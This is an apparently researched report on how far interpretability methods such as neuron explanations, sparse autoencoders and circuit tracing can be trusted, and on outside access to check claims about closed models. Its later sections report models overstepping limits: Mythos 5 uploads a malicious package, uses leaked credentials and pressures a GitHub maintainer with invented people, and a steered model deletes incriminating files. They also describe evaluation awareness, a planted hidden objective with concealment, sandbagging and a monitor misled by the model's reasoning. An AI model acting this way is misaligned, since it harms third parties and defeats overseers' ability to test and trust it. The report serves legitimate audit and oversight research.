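Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2 XL's answers. They gave it a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with the values they had when the prompt said 2000 instead. If those neurons carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations mostly worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words worked much better, but no single neuron was enough to change an answer. The poor result for GPT-4's explanations could therefore also reflect how GPT-2 XL stores information. If a model spreads the year over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect explanation of one of them would fail the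 test.

In their paper, the Stanford team thanked two of the OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, for discussing the evaluation with them. Huang and colleagues still thought the explanations could be useful for exploring hypotheses, but warned against basing decisions on them.

### Are SAE features real?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way around the problem with single neurons, because each SAE feature is a mix of neurons. Some researchers hoped SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model would never lie. Between January and March 2025, four papers and a forum post made this look much less likely.

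Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models that had learned nothing. Some were models from the open Pythia family with their weights from before training, which the developers had published. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. Another language model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and was scored on how well it could use them to recognise where the features were active. In many settings, including the largest model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random models were close to those for the trained one.

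A random model can produce sensible-looking features because its input already has structure. Suppose the activations are $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active concepts and the columns of $D$ are their directions. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random table of weights $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Heap and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the same few concepts are active at the same strengths, just in new directions, and that an SAE may be able to find them. Consistent with this, features from the random models tended to respond to just one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, which suggests that they were becoming more abstract, but the scores did not reflect this difference from the random models.

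Anthropic had made a similar comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and its scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Anthropic's check was probably sound, but its result didn't hold for larger models. Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well learn something real from trained models, but that high average scores don't prove it.

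Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs into the most similar pairs, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Two SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

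Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A single SAE therefore misses features that people would find meaningful, and researchers who fail to find a "deception" feature can't conclude that the model has none. However, SAEs with a sparsity penalty like the one in *Towards Monosemanticity* were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

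One group used Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* to match features between neighbouring layers and reported good matches. DeepMind's team privately told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the set had started from the same random seed, so the good matches probably depended on that choice. Outsiders had the complete tools but still needed to ask before they could interpret the result, because the shared seed was apparently not obvious from what DeepMind had published.

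### Are SAEs better than simpler methods?

Features could be incomplete and inconsistent but still useful. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on two Gemma models using SAEs from *Gemma Scope* and 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia. They measured how well each method could detect a concept in text, and how well it could make the model bring up the concept in its answers. For the second task, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean

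$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is low if any of the three ratings is low. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning the model (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
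| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

The SAEs' poor detection score was largely due to poor feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used examples instead of labels to pick the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well, and steering didn't improve. They accept that Neuronpedia's poor labels partly explain the SAEs' results.

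In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a headline made the front page. They collected 113 datasets and tested whether probes that used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would help someone who already had several other kinds. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured its performance on fresh examples. When they added SAE probes to the options, they picked them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

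The researchers expected SAEs to do better in difficult conditions, such as when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, but found no consistent advantage there either. The test is fairly convincing because it was broad and gave SAEs several chances to succeed. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were on the Google DeepMind team that built *Gemma Scope*, so they had no obvious reason to want its SAEs to fail.

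That team published its own negative results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not found in the training data. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also take little compute. The team announced that, because of this and related work, it would deprioritize fundamental SAE research for now.

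In December 2025 the team explained a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would put less effort into reverse-engineering whole models and more into specific safety problems, measure its progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first. It also released Gemma Scope 2 that month, which is compatible with this change because a team can stop trying to invent better SAEs and still think existing ones are worth giving to other researchers.

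### Where SAEs stand in late 2026

Later evidence has mostly been discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many features SAEs could find in artificial data built from known features. In the version presented at the conference ICML, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE that rebuilds activations well may therefore have the wrong features. Earlier tests on artificial data, including the one in the comments on *Toy Models of Superposition*, had recovered the features almost perfectly, so the results depend heavily on the data and the design. More training text may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

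In May, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a feature was active in posts with a particular tag and inactive in others, the tag became its label. With these labels, steering scores on several of the sites came close to the fine-tuning score in *AxBench* but remained below the prompting score.

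This shows that some SAE features steer a model well, but it doesn't directly reverse the earlier result. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from a list of existing labels. The new labels were also simpler, which raised the scores for prompting too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model. They think SAEs are more useful in research, where steering can test whether a label is right, than in commercial products.

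Researchers still use SAEs. Neuronpedia lists sets of SAEs for recent open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. In the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the field's loss of interest an overcorrection. That seems about right as long as people use SAEs to suggest hypotheses, but there is now strong evidence against treating any one SAE as a complete list of what a model represents.

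### Reproducing circuit tracing

In March 2025 Anthropic published its method for drawing attribution graphs and used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders couldn't inspect Haiku, but they could try the method on open models. That August, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a report on the results, written jointly by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research.

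In the report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe three separate versions of the method, built by EleutherAI, Goodfire and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. These reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma 2 2B read "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", its "Texas" features became active and led to features for saying "Austin". The graph also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes.

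Researchers tested some of the new results by intervening on the model, as well as reading the graph. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found features that tracked where clauses end. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" if "the file" belongs to the first clause, or with "was discarded" if it starts the second. Intervening on these features changed the model's continuation, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

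Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* tested the method on a task that other researchers had already explained by different means. In this task, GPT-2 has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. The graph contained sensible features, such as one that is active only for years ending close to 11 and promotes larger numbers, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The graph also differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. Goodfire concluded that the results support the method but hint that it may break a computation into different pieces from those the model uses.

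The joint report describes a clearer example of this problem. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because researchers train the replacement model, on which the graphs are based, to preserve information but not its geometric arrangement. The replacement model can therefore give the right answers while misrepresenting how the original model gets them.

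A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, the replacement model leaves so much unexplained that the graph doesn't show the important steps.

Anthropic's paper had already described many of these limits, which also apply to its original graphs of Haiku. The report is unusually frank, but it isn't a fully independent test because Lindsey and Ameisen also led the original work. The replications mostly used small models, where the findings were often less exciting by the report's own account. A later paper from outside this group, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), repeated one of the original case studies using neurons instead of learned features and got similar results. This makes the original finding more credible and the specialized tools behind it seem less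 essential.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In 2020 the OpenAI team behind the Circuits thread described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The neuron became a standard example of superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts together. Superposition was the main reason for building SAEs.

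On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had described the neuron, published an essay arguing that they had misread it. He had looked again for what the images might have in common, after seeing them hundreds of times, and decided that the neuron detects V-shapes. InceptionV1 is public, so he could test this on other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes reduce its response. A random mix of cats and cars wouldn't predict any of this, so the V-shape explanation is probably better, at least for this neuron.

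Cammarata also thinks, more broadly, that most apparent mixtures come from neurons that learned one thing and then extended it, such as a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too.

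The essay's most widely quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.)

Many readers compared the 90% with the result of OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata also worked on and which interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger Zvi points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Qwen3-32B is a much newer model, and Cammarata argues that larger models have neurons that are easier to recognise. The 2023 project also used a different standard, requiring a machine to predict a neuron's activations from an explanation, while the new estimate allows a neuron to have minor related meanings besides its main one. The closest comparison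 is a new audit of GPT-2 XL itself, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so any serious error would come from how he judged the neurons.

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main objection is that Cammarata is too generous in deciding that a neuron has a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him. The "iy" neuron shows why people can disagree. Its history makes sense, but it also responds to "do it yourself", so someone who sees it fire can't safely conclude that the text contains "iy".

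Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time will give a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Researchers would have a clear label for each neuron but couldn't see the plan from the labels. Cammarata expects the opposite, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. Nobody has tested this on a whole language model yet.

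Outsiders could settle some of the dispute by repeating the 2023 Stanford test on Qwen3-32B. They would take a random sample of neurons, write down what each explanation predicts, and check both whether the neuron responds to new examples that fit the explanation and whether the things that activate it fit. This would be especially useful for elaborate explanations, such as the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one, because people can probably stretch such a description to cover many examples. Cammarata has promised a technical paper with more details. Until it appears, the 90% is best treated as one experienced researcher's estimate. It also comes from a company that sells interpretability and would benefit if the optimistic view were right.

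### Who made the corrections, and how long they took

The Stanford test of OpenAI's explanations and the joint report on circuit tracing each came about four months after the work they examined. The main criticisms of SAEs came 15 to 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The cat-and-car neuron was reinterpreted only after more than six years, although the model was public and Cammarata came up with the new idea in a few seconds. Releasing a model makes correction possible, but someone has to doubt the accepted explanation enough to look again.

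University groups and the non-profit EleutherAI produced much of the criticism, and developers corrected some of their own findings. Few people do this work. Four people worked on both the Stanford neuron test and *AxBench*. Nanda helped write the Kantamneni paper, Google DeepMind's negative results and the circuit-tracing report, and also became a leading critic of Cammarata's essay. If a few of these researchers changed jobs or lost interest, corrections could come much more slowly.

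Of the developers discussed here, only Google DeepMind clearly changed course because of negative results, when it made SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic has since published other methods, including the Jacobian lens, but it could have done so without this criticism. OpenAI's interest in SAEs after 2023 fits the Stanford team's advice to look beyond single neurons, though the idea was already spreading for other reasons.

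### Negative results that nobody publishes

When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in early 2025, they were surprised to find only two papers showing that SAEs failed to help with a practical task, despite the large amount of research on SAEs. They also knew of only a few papers showing that SAEs did help, each based on a single detailed example. Other researchers probably got negative results too but didn't publish them.

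Their results show how a literature can become too optimistic without anyone being dishonest. SAE probes looked like the best choice on 14 of their 113 datasets. A researcher who studied only one of those 14 could have written an accurate paper about an SAE success, while someone who studied one of the other 99 might have assumed they had made a mistake and moved on.

Stopping too early can also leave readers with too favorable a view of a method. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought SAEs were good at finding flaws in datasets and misleading patterns in the training data, but then they improved the simpler methods they were comparing SAEs with and got similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their findings as "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier.

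Smith and colleagues published their negative results as a forum post because they didn't think the work was a good fit for a paper. That was much better than not publishing them, but informal posts are easier to miss, and a student working alone might not have written up the same result. Most failed experiments don't attract the attention that a well-known team does when it abandons a popular method.

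Critics have incentives too. *AxBench* introduced a new steering method that did better than SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal introduced a new way of labelling features. Both papers may be right, but it is easier to publish a new method that beats the popular one than a finding that none of the methods works very well. Now that scepticism about SAEs is common, researchers may also be less inclined to pursue a modest success with them.

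The negative results are also less independent than they appear, because *AxBench* and the Kantamneni study both relied mainly on *Gemma Scope*. The original *Gemma Scope* SAEs had flaws that Google DeepMind later said it had fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests with another group's SAEs on a Llama model, so those flaws are less likely to explain their result. *AxBench* tested only Gemma models, so its low scores for SAEs are less certain to apply elsewhere.

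## Can outsiders check interpretability claims about a closed model?

Outsiders can check these claims only in part. They can test the behaviour that a reading of the model's internals is meant to explain, but to check the reading itself they need the model's activations, which only the developer can provide. This matters more now that developers, including Anthropic with Claude, use such readings both as evidence that a model is safe to release and to explain why a model did harm.

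### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it noticed the test?

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations where it could gain from doing something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. But more than 80% of the time Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well only because it detected the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule this out either.

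Anthropic's researchers tried to settle the question by suppressing the awareness. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes 14 directions in the activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of phrases. For one pair, the researchers gave the model "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then steered the model away from the resulting direction at every token:

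$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations. For most of the others, the rate was between 1% and 5%, or zero. In one case the model deleted incriminating files that it had refused to touch without steering. When the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, the model never misbehaved, so the misbehavior isn't simply the result of disturbing the model hard enough.

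The 8% that people usually quote is the highest of 14 results. If the true rate were 3% for every direction and the runs were independent, the best of 14 would still reach 8% or more about one time in seven. The rise above zero looks real, but its size is much less certain.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes slightly too far in treating this as a case where the tests had stopped measuring alignment and interpretability researchers repaired them. The same steering produced no misbehaviour on a set of tests about financial crime, and a rate of only a few percent on a set about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. The steering may also have done something other than suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Misbehaving models normally deliberate first, but this one deleted the files without doing so, and Anthropic concedes that the steering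 may have damaged its reasoning. A direction could also mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it suppresses both.

In a further check without steering, the researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, leaving out those that mentioned a test, and examined whether four of the features predicted which answers would be bad. The features did predict bad answers, but only weakly. Together, the experiments suggest that noticing the test accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on some tests. A test might simply remind the model of its principles, so this needn't involve scheming.

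Outsiders could repeat one of Anthropic's supporting experiments without the model's activations. It uses only logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, from an older and a newer model:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the formula exaggerates the changes between the two models. The exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more often, and sooner. A developer could let evaluators run this experiment by giving them full logits for both models, without sharing the weights or activations.

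### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

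In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of the July account. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's live database. Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated.

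Anthropic investigated in several ways, which differ a good deal in how easily other people could repeat them.

| Method | What Anthropic found about Mythos 5 | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | The model clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions and as simulated in 72% | The transcript, which Anthropic released |
| Showing each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems | The transcript and Mythos 5 |
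| Editing the transcript and letting the model continue | Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote, but not what it did | Permission to edit and resume a transcript |
| Reading activations | In 44 of the 234 actions where the model mentioned a simulation, an internal reading suggested that the internet was real | Activations, and Anthropic's tools for reading them |

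The edited transcripts provide the most persuasive evidence. Just before the model settled on its plan, the researchers added realistic details to the evidence it saw. This raised how often the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Momentum therefore seems to explain some of the behaviour.

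The internal readings were less conclusive. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into English, and a newer tool called the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. While the model was calling its environment simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "perhaps" slightly more often than usual. At one point the model wrote about a "simulated" payment page, but the NLA explanation described a real one. Anthropic concludes that these results "weakly" suggest a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state, and it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more.

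A reader could accept that Mythos 5 was reckless and misread the evidence without considering the activations at all. The activation readings matter for the narrower question of whether the model had some internal sign that its own story was false. The public will probably care most about that question, but can't check the answer.

Such explanations are likely to become more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need for forensic investigation and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Another is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems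 this way.

Written reasoning can also mislead the monitors that read it. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed. If models write down less of their reasoning, or give reasons that aren't the real ones, investigators will depend more on activations, and outsiders will be able to check less of what investigators find.

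### What a reader has to take on trust

Researchers make many choices before publishing an interpretability result. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers picked six of the ten SAE features by what the company calls ad hoc methods, and adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect that didn't badly damage the model's answers. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it makes a striking result more likely. Readers can't see what would have happened with other features or strengths.

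The incident report does better in one way, because it gives counts as well as examples, but a count means little without a false-alarm rate. That rate is available for the template lens, which found words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2% in a matched comparison, so about seven in ten of the positions it flagged in the simulation sentences would have been flagged anyway.

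The NLA count of 44 out of 234 has no such comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs sometimes make things up. If they described the surroundings as real in 15% of passages where nothing was in doubt, about 35 of the 44 readings would be noise. At a rate of 1%, only about two would be. Anthropic could measure this rate by running the same NLA on exercises that really were simulated.

Anthropic did run a comparison for another model involved in the incidents, an unreleased research model. The researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. NLA explanations of 10 of the 210 answers described the model as rationalizing. The researchers found no reliable sign of rationalizing in answers where the model accepted that the target was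 real and stopped.

How reassuring this is depends on how many such answers there were. If they were only the 15 left over from the 225, a tool with the same false-alarm rate in both groups would flag none of them about half the time. The signal may also have an innocent explanation, which Anthropic raises about similar readings from Mythos 5. A model writing out an argument for continuing is literally "building a justification for continuing", so the NLA may only be describing the text.

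Other language models did much of the classifying, including deciding whether an answer admitted harm. The researchers wrote the graders' instructions and read the answers the graders flagged, but couldn't check everything, so readers have to trust that the graders worked. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### The hidden-objective experiment

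White-box access is permission to inspect a model's weights or activations. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and collaborators, is the most direct test of whether such access would help outsiders find problems they would otherwise miss. The researchers planted an objective in a model and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate.

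The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, an automatic grader used in training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general objective as well as specific tricks. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

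Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. After three days, the first three teams had all found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, but the fourth had not.

Four teams are too few to establish much. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams also had different members and ideas.

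Even with forty teams, this design couldn't show that interpretability was responsible for the successes, because the successful teams also had the training data. That data included documents about the quirks the model was exploiting, so a good text search could help a lot. Anthropic's later test of NLAs better separates the effect of interpretability from that of access to the training data, because its AI auditor had no training data to search. The NLAs clearly helped the auditor, but it still failed in most attempts.

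The four teams were also all examining a model with something wrong with it, whereas a real auditor must sometimes conclude that a model is fine. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested this harder problem. One group of researchers prepared a mixture of harmless models and models that deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), and another group had to tell them apart. Neither tests of outputs nor simple readings of internals reliably distinguished them. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so they could be mistaken for sandbagging ones.

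### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) make the general case against relying on outputs alone. An auditor who can only send prompts sees a tiny sample of a model's possible behavior and has little way to tell what caused it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, retrain the model to see whether it has hidden abilities, and examine its activations. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The sandbagging game supports their case for access to weights, since the most effective method there was retraining, which an auditor can't do through an ordinary chat window.

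Tests of outputs can still be useful, even if their argument is right. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and that the model often wrote that there was a risk of harm and continued.

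This result is more worrying than the one in Anthropic's September report, where an unambiguous statement always stopped the model from using its original route. The two situations were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had read only Anthropic's analysis might have expected a clear warning to be enough. AISI could discover otherwise because it had access to the model and could choose its own questions.

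Access like this depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic declined to give AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release in September, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model. In April, AISI found a way round all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI reported fixing the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

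METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. In 2025 it examined the company's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage their developers, and agreed that the risk was very low. In a later review it questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but still accepted that the risk was low, according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Such reviews are useful because a reviewer can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, or that it would still hold without some of that evidence. But a reviewer working from the report will probably miss a false reading in it.

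METR's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents will probably go deeper. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic's published summary mentions transcripts and employees, but not activations. If METR can't get activations, it can check most of Anthropic's explanation, but not the claim that the model's internal state differed from its words.

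The review was useful before it began, because preparing for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors come closer to white-box access. According to Zvi, assessors may receive model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests make the models try, whether the models have tried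 during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This seems a sensible compromise, because readers would at least know where the gap was. But Zvi thinks the arrangement falls well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

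### Does the law require any of this?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to allowing such checks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its power to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance with the law or to investigate serious risks. It can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Act doesn't mention weights or activations, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could probably ask for them, though a company might argue that a less intrusive test would be enough. Only the Commission has this power, so a university group can't use it to check a published claim.

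California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These requirements don't entitle the state or anyone else to inspect a model's weights or activations. A company could include interpretability results in its report, but doesn't have to, and SB 53 sets no standard for them.

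In early December 2026, the US Congress was discussing three major proposals, none of which was law. All three would set up government evaluations of advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside companies. This would make white-box checks more practical, but the evaluators would still need a right to see activations, and the skill and computers to analyze them.

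Anthropic's position is mixed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has called for mandatory independent testing and for evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's. But Wiblin complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the company also circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped US states from requiring independent evaluations. It is consistent to want a single national rule and no state rules, but the risk is that the state rules disappear and the national one is weaker or slow to arrive.

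### Security, secrecy and some ways round them

Developers have good reason to object to white-box access, because each additional person with access makes a leak of the model's weights more likely, and a small non-profit is probably easier to hack than a large AI company. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and now keeps its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters.

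However, auditors can inspect weights without taking them away. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's premises or run white-box tests remotely through an interface. They also point to legal agreements like those that bind auditors in other industries. An evaluator working inside one of Anthropic's restricted clusters would need to copy out only the results.

Secrecy about a model's architecture is harder to deal with, but evaluators can do some checks without knowing it. For example, an evaluator can count how often an NLA's explanations describe a simulated exercise as real, using only the transcripts and the explanations. The developer could keep the activations secret, as well as which layer they came from.

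This suggests a service that developers could offer with little effort, even to researchers they wouldn't give direct access to the model. An outside researcher would choose a set of prompts without the company's help, send them in, and say in advance which readings would count as a hit. The company would run its published method and return every reading, including the unremarkable ones. That would be enough, for example, to measure how often the Jacobian lens gives false alarms on honest file edits.

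The company would still control the computer, so the researcher would have to trust it not to falsify the output. That requires much less trust than relying on the company to choose which prompts, features and readings to publish, because those choices could mislead people unintentionally, while falsification would have to be deliberate. An evaluator with access to the cluster could also rerun a random sample of the requests, which would make cheating risky.

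## How do publication norms for interpretability compare with those for capability results?

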